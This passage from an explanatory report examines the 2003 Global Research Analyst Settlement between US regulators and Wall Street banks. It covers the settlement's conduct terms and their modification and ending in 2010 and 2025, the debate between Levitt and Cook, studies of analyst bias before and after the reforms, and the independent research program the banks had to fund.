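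These were some of the largest penalties in the history of US securities enforcement, and the firms could not deduct them from their taxes or claim them on insurance. But Salomon's $400 million was only about half of the banking fees it had earned between 1999 and 2001 from the companies Grubman covered.

Deutsche Bank's penalty included $7.5 million for withholding email. The SEC alleged that the bank had assured investigators it had produced everything, when it had handed over less than a quarter. The bank later produced another 227,000 messages, and the delay held up the investigation for more than a year.

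Before approving the 2003 settlement, Judge William Pauley found a conflict of interest in it. An affiliate of one of the defendants was to collect a fee for managing the court accounts that would hold the money. According to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*, the parties agreed to use the Federal Reserve Bank of New York instead, and Pauley approved the settlement in October 2003.

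### What the banks agreed to change

Each bank also accepted a long list of conduct terms. The SEC's *Addendum A*, in the version Deutsche Bank signed, runs to 27 pages, and most of its terms close off a route bankers had used to reach analysts.

The first route was the research budget, much of which had come from banking. Under the settlement, senior managers set the budget without input from bankers or regard to particular banking revenues. They could still consider the whole firm's revenue, so a good year for banking could increase the research budget.

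The settlement also required separate chains of command for research and banking. One executive could still oversee the heads of both, as long as that executive had no direct responsibility for banking. The reporting rules alone would not have stopped Merrill's bankers from going to the firm's president about Enron's complaint, as they did in 1998. A separate term came closer to preventing this by requiring each firm to have policies that barred bankers from trying to influence research in order to win business. Firms also had to tell employees to report any attempt to the firm's lawyers or compliance staff.

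Pay had been the bankers' most direct means of influence over analysts. The settlement ended their say in analysts' pay and performance reviews. It also barred firms from basing analysts' pay on banking revenue, again with an exception for the results of the whole firm, so Blodget's list of more than 52 deals would not have counted in his review. A significant part of an analyst's pay had to depend on measures of the quality and accuracy of the analyst's work.

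Bankers also lost their say in which companies the analysts covered. A firm could still adopt a general policy of covering every company whose shares it underwrote, which preserved part of what companies had wanted from a bank with a well-known analyst. A firm that dropped a company had to publish a final report explaining why. This requirement would have prevented Grubman's group from quietly dropping companies to avoid giving them a poor rating.

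The settlement barred analysts from pitches, where banks compete for a company's business, and from roadshows, where a company and its bankers present an offering to investors. An analyst at a pitch can hardly avoid suggesting that the company will get a good report if it hires the bank. According to the SEC, some of Deutsche Bank's written pitches had implied this.

The strictest term was the firewall, which banned conversations between bankers and analysts about their work except in listed situations. A banker who wanted an analyst's opinion of a proposed deal had to ask through research managers or in the presence of a lawyer or compliance officer, who became known as a chaperone. The settlement allowed these conversations because analysts can be useful critics of a deal. If the committee that approved deals asked for an analyst's views, the analyst had to have a chance to speak without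 the deal's bankers in the room. The firewall would have barred Salomon's head of banking from phoning Grubman alone in April 2001 to talk him out of six downgrades.

Other terms gave investors and regulators more to check. Each bank had to publish its analysts' ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts every quarter. The first page of every report had to state that the bank did or sought business with the companies it covered. This warning was the same on every report, so it could not help readers decide which reports to distrust.

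Each bank also had to hire an independent monitor to check its compliance. Because the bank was paying its own examiner, the terms included safeguards against a conflict of interest. Regulators had to accept the choice of monitor, and the bank could not dismiss the monitor without the SEC staff's consent. The monitor could not take any other work from the bank until three years after the review. The monitor's report went to regulators, and the terms protected it from public disclosure.

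The ten firms also volunteered, outside the formal terms, to restrict "spinning", in which a bank gives executives shares in popular IPOs, hoping to win their companies' business.

### Rules for the rest of the industry

The settlement bound only the firms that signed it. Other brokers came under general rules, some of which predated the settlement.

| Rule | Who is bound | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
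| NASD Rule 2711 (2002) | All NASD brokers | No banker input into analysts' pay; no analysts soliciting banking business |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Regulators, who had to write rules for brokers | Barriers between analysts and bankers |
| Regulation Analyst Certification (2003) | Analysts | A signed statement that a report gives the analyst's real opinion, and disclosure of any pay tied to that opinion |
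| Global Settlement (2003–2004) | Twelve banks | Separate budgets; no banker role in pay or coverage; no pitches; chaperoned conversations |
| FINRA Rule 2241 (2015) | All FINRA brokers | The limits of Rule 2711; no banker review of draft reports; no early release of research to favored clients; management of all material conflicts |

The certification rule most directly addresses the problem in the emails Spitzer uncovered. In the same week he called InfoSpace a "powder keg", Blodget would have had to sign a statement that his top rating on the stock reflected his own opinion.

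Rule 2241 and the settlement differ mainly in how they treat conversations between analysts and bankers. The settlement prohibited all conversations except those it listed as exceptions. Rule 2241 requires each firm to have barriers and procedures "reasonably designed" to insulate analysts from bankers, but lets the firm decide what those are, including whether to use chaperones.

### The changes of 2010

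The parties to the settlement expected general rules to replace it. A term would lapse if regulators adopted a rule expressly meant to supersede it. For any term still in force after about five years, the parties expected the SEC to agree to changes unless it thought they would harm the public interest. A court also had to approve any changes.

In August 2009 the banks told the court they believed all the remaining terms should be removed. The SEC wanted to keep many of them, so the banks narrowed their request. In March 2010 Pauley removed the terms that the industry's own rules already covered, including the bans on banker input into analysts' pay and on soliciting business, according to the SEC's *Court Approves Modifications to Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2010). The separate budgets, the physical separation of the departments, the limits on coverage decisions and the chaperone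 requirement remained in force.

Pauley refused one request, which the SEC had not opposed, to let the banks' bankers ask analysts about market and industry trends without a chaperone. In his order, *S.E.C v. Bear, Stearns & Co* (2010), he called this change inconsistent with the original judgments and "contrary to the public interest". He had a practical reason to worry, because a conversation about industry trends can easily become one about a particular company.

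As a result, the settling banks faced stricter rules than their competitors. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended that the SEC formally assess whether any of the remaining terms should become rules for all firms, and the SEC agreed to do so. FINRA's Rule 2241, adopted in 2015, did not include a general chaperone requirement.

### The end in 2025

The banks went back to court in June and December 2025 to have the remaining terms ended. They argued that Rule 2241 now dealt with the same conflicts, and that a separate regime for a few banks cost money without protecting investors any better. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists three kinds of contact that the banks described as harmless but that the settlement prohibited:

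- A banker asks an analyst for the dial-in details of a public research call.
- A banker silently listens to an analyst's call with a company's managers.
- A banker tells an analyst that a client would like an introduction.

The first is plainly harmless, and a rule that forbids it is too broad. The second is less clearly harmless. An analyst may well hesitate to ask a chief executive an awkward question if a banker who wants the company's business is on the line, even if the banker never speaks.

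On December 5 the SEC consented to ending these terms, stating that this was in the public interest, although in 2009 it had thought the public interest required keeping them. The SEC (2025) cited Rule 2241 and the settlement's own provision for replacement, but did not explain in its announcement why the chaperone was no longer needed.

Commissioner Mark Uyeda gave fuller reasons in a statement published as Markets Media's *SEC Amends Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). He noted that the public had never been able to comment on the terms because they came out of an enforcement case. He also blamed regulation for a decline in research since 2004, particularly on small and medium-sized companies, and expected the change to produce more research. He presented Regulation Analyst Certification as one of the developments since 2004 that had made the settlement outdated, but it already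 existed when the banks settled, and the settlement's text refers to it.

The court has since approved the changes, according to *Time to Move On*, an article by Robert Cook, the chief executive of FINRA. Cook was responding to Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman who had attacked the decision.

### Levitt against Cook

Levitt published *The SEC May Make Wall Street Analysts Corrupt Again* in the Wall Street Journal in December 2025. According to Cook, Levitt argued that the general rules are inadequate and that investors still need the settlement to protect them from tainted research. He was particularly concerned about losing the chaperone.

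There is a good case for requiring a chaperone, because a banker can put pressure on an analyst in a short conversation that leaves no record, and the analyst has reasons not to report it. A chaperone rule is also easier to enforce than a standard such as "reasonably designed". An examiner only has to find out whether someone from compliance was present, rather than judge whether a firm's whole system was good enough, probably after something has gone wrong.

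Cook replied that the rules already prohibit what matters most. Bankers cannot review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and analysts cannot solicit banking business. The rules also apply to more than 250 firms that the settlement never covered, and they address conflicts unrelated to banking, which the settlement mostly left out. In Cook's view, firms differ too much for a single chaperone rule to suit them all.

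The number of firms is a strong argument for having Rule 2241 but a weaker one for ending the settlement, because the settling banks were already subject to both. Regulators could have made the rules uniform by extending the chaperone requirement to all firms, the sort of option the GAO had asked the SEC to consider.

Levitt and Cook drew opposite lessons from enforcement cases over an IPO in 2014. An analyst at a firm outside the settlement had improperly solicited business while the firm was competing for a role in the offering. Levitt used this to illustrate the danger of ending the settlement. Cook answered that FINRA had used its own rules to bring a case against that firm, and had at the same time brought cases against several banks in the settlement whose analysts had done the same thing. The settlement had not prevented the misconduct at those banks, and FINRA had been able to punish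 the other firm without it.

Cook is right that Levitt chose a poor example. It is also a weak test of the settlement, because in 2010 Pauley had removed the settlement's ban on soliciting business. By 2014 the settling banks and their competitor were under the same industry ban, so it isn't surprising that their analysts behaved alike. The cases somewhat weaken Cook's argument too, since the industry ban failed to deter analysts at several firms and is one of the protections he now relies on.

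Cook also pointed out that regulators had not brought a single research case under the settlement since it took effect. The settlement may have been redundant, or banks may have obeyed it because a chaperone made violations difficult, and we can't tell which from the absence of cases.

Two SEC division directors, Jamie Selway and Keith Cassidy, sided with Cook and called the current rules "more enforceable in practice". They accused defenders of the settlement of favoring "nostalgia over progress". Lofchie, the lawyer who reported their statement in *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement*, wanted regulators to go further than ending the settlement and loosen or abolish the rules on how banks pay analysts and choose which companies to cover.

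### FINRA's plan to streamline its rules

Rule 2241 may itself change. In July 2025 SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, asked FINRA to simplify it (*Form Meets Function*, 2025). SIFMA proposed replacing some specific disclosures with a standard notice that a firm may do business with the company it covers, adding details only where the firm found a material conflict. It also asked FINRA to drop the requirement to disclose pay tied to banking revenue, because the rule already prohibits such pay.

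The first request would bring back the weakness of the settlement's front-page warning, because a notice that appears on every report doesn't help readers tell a bank's best client from a company it has never worked for. The second would do readers little harm as long as firms obey the ban.

By April 2026 FINRA had not yet proposed streamlining its research rules. According to the law blog Free Writings, FINRA's progress report that month listed this as a plan, separate from the changes it had filed with the SEC and those its board had approved but not yet filed. FINRA also said that any changes would be consistent with the applicable statutes. It could therefore loosen many details, but only Congress could remove the barriers that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires.

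### The issuer's power over access

The settlement's conduct terms applied only to the banks, so executives at the companies that analysts covered could still refuse to speak to an analyst who criticized them. The terms required a chaperone when analysts spoke with bankers, but not when they spoke with a company's managers.

The investigators had seen this kind of pressure in the banks' own email. ThinkAdvisor's *Parent of Thomas Weisel Asset Management Settles SEC Charges* (2004) quotes an analyst at Thomas Weisel Partners who worried about downgrading a company due to appear at the firm's investor conference, because "they will assuredly pull from our conference and we can't afford that". Because the threat was to the conference, the analyst could have felt it without ever speaking to a banker.

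An analyst at Deutsche Bank told an executive of Getty Images, a banking client, that he had kept his April 2002 price target modest so as not to put the executive "under any near-term pressure by raising the bar too high". The settlement could stop the bank from rewarding the analyst for banking fees, but not keep him from wanting to please the executive.

One term of the settlement tied a significant part of analysts' pay to accuracy. If Lim was right that help from managers makes forecasts more accurate, this term may even have increased analysts' need for access, because they had more to lose when a company's managers stopped talking to them.

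## How analyst research changed after the settlement and Rule 2711

Analysts became less optimistic around the time the new rules took effect, but share prices had also just collapsed and Spitzer had published the Merrill emails. Either event could have made analysts more cautious without any new rule. Studies of this period differ mainly in how well they separate these causes.

### More sell ratings

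Brad Barber, Reuven Lehavy, Maureen McNichols and Brett Trueman examined 438,000 ratings that 463 banks and brokers issued from January 1996 to June 2003. The table's buy and sell percentages come from the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004), and the holds are the remainder.

| Date | Buy | Hold | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|
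| Peak, mid-2000 | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| Mid-2002 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| End of 2002 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| June 2003 | 42% | 41% | 17% |

Almost half of the fall in buy ratings came in the second half of 2002, when Rule 2711 began to require every research report to show what percentage of the firm's ratings were buys, holds and sells. A reader who learns that a broker rates three-quarters of its stocks a buy can see that its buy ratings don't mean much.

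The returns on these stocks suggest that the information was useful. Stocks upgraded to a buy by the brokers who used that rating least outperformed stocks upgraded by the brokers who used it most by an average of half a percentage point a month. LeCompte reports in *Aggregate Analyst Sentiment in the Long Run* that these differences shrank after 2002, perhaps because brokers' ratings had become more alike.

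The timing suggests that the rule led to the new sell ratings, but the market also fell steeply in 2002. LeCompte points out that analysts as a group were most optimistic when share prices were high, so some of those ratings would probably have come without the rule. Lehavy thought that the rule and the falling market both contributed.

A falling market is a weaker explanation for how abruptly some firms changed. Morgan Stanley's analysts at one point rated 64 percent of their stocks a buy, 36 percent a hold and none a sell. A year later, after the bank had overhauled its rating system, they rated 33 percent a buy, 45 percent a hold and 22 percent a sell, according to Institutional Investor.

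Madureira (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, compared the ten original settling banks with the next ten largest brokers. Both groups became less optimistic, but the settling banks began to issue pessimistic ratings much more often than the others.

### From five rating levels to three

Many brokers replaced their five rating levels with three at about this time. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) studied this change by comparing ratings from November 2000 to August 2002 with those from September 2002 to the end of 2004. Optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ratings became more common.

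Ratings as a whole did not become more useful. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review of ten studies of the reforms, lists Kadan and colleagues' paper among three that found investors learned the same amount or less from rating changes after the reforms. If buy ratings became more informative, holds and sells presumably became less so. When only 2 percent of ratings were sells, an analyst who issued one must have felt strongly about it. Once firms had to publish the percentage of their ratings in each category, analysts may have issued some sells to improve those figures.

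After the reforms, underwriters' analysts were largely no longer more likely than other analysts to rate a banking client a buy. But in an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Kadan and their coauthors reported that affiliated analysts were still especially reluctant to be pessimistic about banking clients, so a client might get a hold where another company would get a sell.

The new scales make all these results harder to interpret. An analyst with a mildly favorable view can choose the level below "strong buy" on a five-level scale, but has to choose buy or hold on a three-level scale. If the analyst chooses hold, the ratings look less optimistic even though the analyst's view hasn't changed.

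Tseng and Wilson (2019), in *Changes in Recommendation Rating Systems, Analyst Optimism, and Investor Response*, found that the fall in optimism around mergers and share offerings was concentrated at brokers that had adopted three-level rating scales. The fall was generally larger among analysts with the strongest reasons to please the company. For share offerings, they counted "strong buy" and "buy" as the same rating, so the loss of the top level could not by itself have produced the result. Still, all but one of the twelve settling banks adopted three levels immediately after the reforms, so it is very difficult to separate the effect of the new scale from that of the settlement.

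Researchers can also check ratings against the same analysts' earnings forecasts. Barniv and colleagues, whose study GAO also reviewed, used the forecasts to estimate what each share was worth. Before Regulation FD, analysts gave their better ratings to shares that looked expensive by this estimate. For example, an analyst might recommend buying a share at $60 even though the analyst's own forecasts imply it is worth $50.

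This relationship weakened after Regulation FD and reversed after the reforms of 2002 and 2003, when analysts gave better ratings to shares that looked cheap. The method assumes that analysts value companies the same way the researchers do, which may not be true. But that assumption was no more reliable after the reforms than before, so a mismatch in valuation methods doesn't easily explain the change.

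### Smaller errors in earnings forecasts

Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, studied about 1.6 million annual earnings forecasts for 7,315 US companies, covering fiscal years 1996 to 2006. They divided the forecasts at October 2000, when Regulation FD took effect, and December 2002, when regulators first announced the settlement.

| Forecasts made | Average bias, % of share price | On a $40 share |
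|---|---|---|
| Before Regulation FD | 1.72 | 69 cents |
| Between the two dates | 1.97 | 79 cents |
| After the settlement was announced | 0.41 | 16 cents |

The median bias almost vanished, at −0.1, 0.0 and 0.0 percent for fiscal years 2004 to 2006. The drift from high forecasts to low ones over the year, which Richardson and his coauthors had documented, nearly disappeared too. Almost two years before the end of the fiscal year, the median forecast was too high by 2.3 percent of the share price for fiscal 2002 and too low by 0.3 percent for fiscal 2006.

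The recession that began in 2001 makes it hard to judge Regulation FD's effect from averages alone. Forecasts were slightly worse on average after the rule, but even honest analysts would have missed badly in the recession. For companies whose fiscal year ended in December 2001, analysts had forecast average earnings of 3.7 percent of the share price, and the companies earned 0.7 percent.

Hovakimian and Saenyasiri therefore controlled for economic growth and for whether each company had made a loss or earned less than the year before. With these controls, the bias was 0.24 percentage points lower after Regulation FD than before it, and 0.96 points lower after the settlement. On a $40 share that is about 10 cents and 38 cents. (Because a company's actual earnings are also part of the forecast error, these controls are open to the same objection as those of Eames and Glover.)

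The decline after Regulation FD was concentrated among small companies and companies with few analysts, as one would expect from Lim's argument. The decline after the settlement was much more widespread, appearing in 11 of 12 business sectors, and was no greater at small companies than at large ones.

A strong economy probably doesn't explain why forecasts looked less optimistic after the settlement. Strong growth can have that effect by pushing earnings above expectations, but the US economy grew by 3.2 to 3.9 percent a year from 2004 to 2006, a little more slowly than in the late 1990s, when forecasts were much too high.

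It is less clear that the settlement itself caused the decline in bias. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri use "Global Settlement" to cover Rule 2711 and the other reforms of the time, and say that separating their effects is impossible. They also found that the bias fell by about the same amount at the twelve settling banks as at other firms. They suggest that the other firms feared being investigated next. Analysts at smaller firms may also have had less to gain from optimism once the big banks stopped hiring people for it.

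Before the reforms, Lin and McNichols found that underwriters' analysts published almost the same earnings forecasts as other analysts. If banking ties hardly affected those forecasts, cutting the ties should not have improved them so much. Something else that affected all analysts at once may have caused part of the improvement, and a study that only compares the industry before and after the reforms can't rule this out.

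### Sanctioned banks and their competitors

*Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) used a better comparison, between the twelve banks that came under the settlement and the banks that did not. The crash, the scandal and Rule 2711 affected both groups, so if favoritism toward clients fell much more at the twelve, the settlement is the most likely reason.

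The study used ratings from 1998 to 2009. It subtracted from each rating the median rating of all analysts covering that stock, so bad news that made every analyst equally gloomy about a company would not change the result. It defined affiliation bias as the gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts on this measure. A bank counted as affiliated if it had underwritten the company's shares or bonds or advised it on a merger. Most earlier studies had looked only at share offerings, so they would have treated a bank that had underwritten only a company's bonds as independent.

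The figures in this example are invented. They show how far the average rating was above the median, counting each rating level as one point.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned banks, affiliated analysts | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sanctioned banks, unaffiliated analysts | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Other banks, affiliated analysts | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Other banks, unaffiliated analysts | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The affiliation bias falls from 0.16 to 0.03 at the sanctioned banks and from 0.16 to 0.15 at the other banks. Whatever reduced bias everywhere accounts for 0.01 of the 0.13 drop at the sanctioned banks, and the remaining 0.12 is the estimated effect of having been part of the settlement.

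Before the settlement, analysts at both the sanctioned banks and the other banks favored their banks' clients. Afterward, the bias fell by as much as 81 percent at the sanctioned banks but remained strong at the others, according to Larocque (2017) in a summary of the study for a Harvard Law School forum. Affiliated analysts at the other banks continued to issue more favorable ratings and fewer unfavorable ones. The change from five rating levels to three did not explain the difference.

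Corwin and his coauthors concluded that the industry-wide rules did little to reduce bankers' influence at large banks outside the settlement. This is consistent with the fall in buy ratings after Rule 2711, because a firm can cut its buy ratings from 70 percent to 45 percent and still reserve them for its banking clients. The percentages that firms must publish under the rule show how optimistic a firm is overall, but not which companies get the buy ratings.

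The results are also compatible with those of Hovakimian and Saenyasiri, who found no difference between the two groups of banks. They studied earnings forecasts, where banking ties had already shown little effect. They also compared all analysts at the twelve banks with all analysts elsewhere, whether or not their employer had a relationship with the company.

In *Changes in Analysts' Stock Recommendations Following Regulatory Action Against Their Brokerage*, Call, Sharp and Wong (2019) studied routine regulatory action against brokers and found that analysts became less positively biased both at the firms involved and at other firms. This is harder to reconcile with the findings of Corwin and his coauthors. If the settlement had frightened other banks in the same way, the comparison would understate its total effect, because the other banks would have improved too. But in Corwin and his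 coauthors' data, these banks still favored their clients.

Analysts abroad provide another comparison because the new US rules did not apply to them. Wu, Wilson and Wu (2017), in *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias*, studied ratings around mergers. Affiliated analysts' optimism fell significantly more in the United States than elsewhere over the 180 days surrounding an announcement, but the evidence for the 90 days before an announcement was mixed.

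FINRA's enforcement record fits the difference between the two groups of banks, although it includes few cases. From 2005 to 2010, FINRA brought ten cases over conflicts between research and banking, five of them against settling banks. According to GAO, those five were mostly about missing disclosures, while three of the other five were about bankers influencing analysts' pay.

### Why the sanctioned banks changed

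The comparison does not show which part of the settlement worked, because the twelve banks faced large fines, public disgrace, outside monitors, the firewall and the prospect of worse punishment if regulators caught them again. Corwin and his coauthors emphasize that the banks could expect to lose more by publishing biased research.

The bias at the sanctioned banks also took time to disappear, and was gone by 2009. Immediately after the settlement, the remaining bias seemed to come from analysts who had worked at those banks before the settlement. Their replacements showed no bias. At the other banks, new analysts favored clients just as the old ones had. Larocque attributes the difference to changes in culture, hiring or training.

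The firewall applied to both old and new analysts, so if it alone had been responsible, the two groups should have changed at about the same speed within the same bank. The difference between them suggests that hiring or training mattered too. But the firewall may still have been necessary, because strict rules may lead a bank to hire more independent analysts by making those who defer to its bankers less useful to them.

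Regulators also didn't choose the twelve banks at random. They were among the most prominent in the industry, with the most to lose from another scandal, so a smaller bank might have responded differently to the same terms. Like earlier comparisons of affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, the study can't detect any optimism that both groups share.

### Lost coverage and departing analysts

Once analysts could no longer help win deals, banks had less reason to pay for them. In September 2003, IR Impact's *Losing coverage* warned of a growing shortage of investment analysis and advised companies, particularly small ones, to send senior managers directly to investors.

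Companies and investors found substitutes. IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014) credits the settlement with the growth of independent research firms, services that sell access to management, and research paid for by the companies it covers. A company that pays for its own report has more direct influence over the analyst than a banking client had.

*The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* cites evidence from Guan, Lu and Wong that an exceptionally large number of analysts on Institutional Investor's star list left sell-side research because the settlement had changed how their banks could pay them. Some of these departures may not have hurt investors much, since Grubman and Blodget had also been stars. But Guan, Lu and Wong also found, in data from 1998 to 2007, that investment bank analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate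 relative to those of other analysts.

Forecasts can become less biased and less accurate at the same time. The reforms may have reduced the bias in analysts' forecasts while the loss of experienced analysts increased their other errors. The average forecast would then have been closer to the truth, but individual forecasts would more often have been far too high or far too low.

Evidence on whether ratings became more useful to investors is also mixed. GAO identified one study in which following analysts' ratings became more profitable after Rule 2711 and two that found no general improvement. Cliff examined ratings from 1992 to 2005 and found that the market reacted more strongly to buy and sell ratings after the rule, contrary to the three studies that found no gain in information.

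Coverage continued to decline. According to Cook, a 2022 study by SEC staff confirmed that analysts were covering fewer companies, especially small ones. Cook attributes this to a variety of factors, while Commissioner Uyeda put more of the blame on regulation. But trading commissions, which paid for much of the research that banking did not, had been falling since 1975. Showing that the settlement was responsible would require evidence that the twelve banks dropped more small companies than their competitors did, not just that coverage fell across the industry.

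Lost coverage could also undo some of the reforms' benefits. Hong and Kacperczyk found that forecasts became more optimistic when a company lost an analyst, particularly if it had few to begin with. The analysts who still cover small companies, where coverage has fallen most, therefore face the least competitive pressure to be honest.

### Other sources of optimism

The reforms left trading commissions as the main direct source of money for research at US brokers. Lehmer and colleagues linked optimistic forecasts to a larger share of trading. They also found that analysts who had generated a lot of trading at one broker did so again after moving to another. The trading seems to follow the analyst, which gives brokers a reason to hire and keep analysts who attract it. In a 2015 survey that Lehmer and colleagues cite, 44 percent of analysts said success at generating underwriting business or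 trading commissions was very important to their pay.

From January 2018, Europe's MiFID II rules required fund managers to pay for research separately from trading. This should have weakened European analysts' incentive to generate trading commissions, although some investors argued that fixed fees would make it harder to reward good research. Britain allowed joint payments for research and trading again in 2024, and the EU did the same from June 2026.

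Some investors also prefer optimistic ratings, at least for shares they already own. Sallie Krawcheck, then chief executive of the research firm Sanford C. Bernstein, told the magazine Institutional Investor that institutional investors had phoned to demand she fire an analyst for putting a sell rating on a stock they held.

Analysts who cover banks have a particular reason to please the companies they judge, which might one day employ them. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017) found that these analysts were relatively more optimistic in their first forecast of the year, and more pessimistic in their last, for banks that were possible future employers than for other banks. The pattern became stronger after the settlement, and analysts who followed it more closely were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

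Under the three-level scales, analysts could no longer distinguish a strong buy from an ordinary one, so they began to call their favorite stocks "top picks". A study of 3,563 such picks by 113 brokers between 1999 and 2016 found that they were more likely than ordinary buys to be stocks of banking clients. Even so, they were better investments on average, according to Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*.

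The bad picks were more likely to have had a strategic purpose. Institutions, unlike individual investors, tended to avoid them. Analysts whose picks failed were more likely to end up at lower-ranked brokers, so they bore at least some of the consequences.

### Evidence from loosening the rules

In 2012 the JOBS Act loosened restrictions on analysts, letting them take a larger part in the IPOs of smaller companies. Dambra, Field and colleagues (2018) found that after the Act, analysts involved in an IPO issued more optimistic and less accurate research when they began covering the company, and that share prices reacted less to it. Investors who bought after these first reports lost more than 3 percent by the company's next earnings release, while the companies, analysts and banks appeared to benefit.

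This is a reason to worry about the SEC's decision to end the settlement's terms in December 2025, but that decision differs from the JOBS Act. The JOBS Act affected analysts during an IPO, when a bank has the most to gain from a favorable report. Rule 2241 still bars analysts at the former settling banks from soliciting banking business.

Corwin and his coauthors' results don't settle the matter either, because their data end in 2009, before Judge Pauley removed many of the settlement's terms in 2010. The study therefore tested a stricter regime than the one the SEC ended. A new comparison could use ratings from 2026 onward. If the remaining terms were still restraining the settling banks, affiliation bias should now rise at those banks and stay about the same at their competitors.

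## The independent research that the settlement paid for

Most of the settlement's terms were meant to make the banks' own analysts more honest. The settlement also required each bank, for five years, to buy research from firms that did no investment banking and offer it to its customers free. A customer whose broker recommended a stock could then check whether an analyst with no stake in the bank's deals agreed.

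### How the reports reached customers

Each bank had to keep contracts with at least three independent research firms. The banks had to start offering the reports by July 26, 2004, according to WatersTechnology's *Banks Choose Independent Providers*, and GAO notes that the obligation expired in July 2009 for most of them. Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel settled later, so they started later. Their contributions brought the program's budget to $460 million, or about $92 million a year. The annual figure is about 5 percent of the $1.7 billion that the eight largest research departments spent on US stocks in 2003.

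Bear Stearns's settlement terms, which the State of Maine published, applied only to companies that the bank's own analysts covered, so the program could not provide research on companies that the banks did not cover. It also did not guarantee three opinions on each company. If no independent provider covered a company, the bank could keep publishing its own report alone, as long as it took reasonable steps to get independent coverage. A bank that stopped covering a company had to try to supply independent research on it for another 18 months.

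A broker who phoned a customer to suggest buying a stock had to mention during the call that free independent research on the company was available. If the customer bought the stock, the trade confirmation and later account statements had to show the independent ratings along with the bank's own. Because the confirmation arrived after the trade, a customer who had not asked for the report might learn only after buying that the independent analyst rated the stock a sell. Institutions with at least $10 million invested did not get these notices unless they asked for them.

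### The independent consultants

A bank that chose the independent research itself would have had a reason to choose research that rarely challenged its own, so each bank got an independent consultant. The consultant had to consult the bank but made the final decision on which research to buy. Both the bank and the regulators had to accept the consultant, and the regulators approved the fee. The consultant could not have had a significant financial relationship with the bank in the previous three years, and could not have any financial relationship with it for three years afterward.

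The consultants had to consider whether a research firm had enough other clients to be independent of the bank, how accurate its past work was, what it cost and how much the bank's customers used it. They also had to report to regulators every year on the research they had bought and its cost. The terms did not require them to report whether the research was accurate or whether anyone read it.

Piper Jaffray's $7.5 million went to five firms, including Morningstar, Standard & Poor's and Zacks, according to WatersTechnology's *Settlement Firms Confirm Choices*. Each firm received an average of $300,000 a year over five years. Merrill's providers included Morningstar and BNY Jaywalk, which distributed many firms' research on one platform. Jaywalk had won business from four of the ten banks by the time WatersTechnology published *Independence Day*.

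The definition of independent research was fairly loose. It included surveys of other analysts' ratings compiled by an unaffiliated firm, even if some of those ratings came from investment banks. Regulators seem to have noticed the problem, because under the terms the SEC agreed with Deutsche Bank in 2004, if a bank showed only one independent rating for a company, that rating could not be a consensus of analysts' ratings.

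### Few customers opened the reports

The consultants' first reports covered the period to mid-2005, by which time the ten original banks had spent nearly $74 million. Crossing Wall Street's *The $74 Million Research That No One Wants*, a blog post from November 2005, quotes a press account of what they found:

| Bank | Spent on independent research | Use by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch | $13 million | Little feedback, though the consultant thought customers used the reports "extensively" |
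| CSFB | Nearly $10 million | 110 retail customers in the first year; most of the 10,000 website hits came from the bank's own brokers |
| Goldman Sachs | $8 million | 408 website visitors in July 2004, rising to a monthly high of about 722 in 2005 |
| Lehman Brothers | Not given | Less than 1 percent of hits on the bank's website |

CSFB spent about $90,000 on independent research for each retail customer who opened the site. This figure somewhat overstates the failure, because CSFB had few retail customers and its brokers may have passed on what they read. Website hits also leave out customers who saw an independent rating on an account statement. A customer who noticed a "sell" next to the bank's "buy" got much of what the program offered without opening a report. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happened.

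The consultants added to the cost. UBS, which had to spend $25 million on research over five years, paid its consultant $1.6 million for about 3,700 hours of work over two years.

Some critics had expected the money to be wasted. Marshall Blume, a finance professor at the Wharton School, argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short* that no large group of investors earned unusually high returns from readily available research, honest or not. If he was right, the customers who ignored the reports lost nothing. But the program also aimed to stop investors from acting on misleading ratings, and research could help with that even if it never let them beat the market.

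### Independent analysts against the banks

Data from the years before the program began gave good evidence for it. *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) examined ratings from January 1996 to June 2003. Independent firms' buy recommendations outperformed those of investment banks by 3.1 basis points (0.031 percent) a day, or almost 8 percentage points a year.

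The banks' hold and sell ratings, however, were better than the independents'. The University of Michigan's *Buying stocks?* found that stocks the banks rated hold or sell underperformed those the independents rated hold or sell by 4.5 percentage points a year. The banks' analysts may have given poor ratings only in the clearest cases.

The banks' buy recommendations performed poorly mainly after the Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000. By the time customers received the first independent reports, in July 2004, the banks had already cut their buy ratings sharply. The program may therefore have addressed a problem that other reforms had largely dealt with.

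Later comparisons are less favorable to the independents. Casey found that share prices responded less to independent analysts' rating changes than to those of investment banks, and that portfolios based on the banks' ratings generally did better (*Do independent research analysts issue more or less informative recommendation revisions?*, 2013). The market reacted 18.7 percent more strongly to the banks' upgrades after the settlement than before, so an upgrade that used to raise a share price by 2 percent would now raise it by about 2.4 percent.

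Independent analysts were not always more skeptical. In a study GAO reviewed, Clarke and colleagues found that after the reforms, analysts at firms with banking business issued fewer strong buy ratings than independent analysts did.

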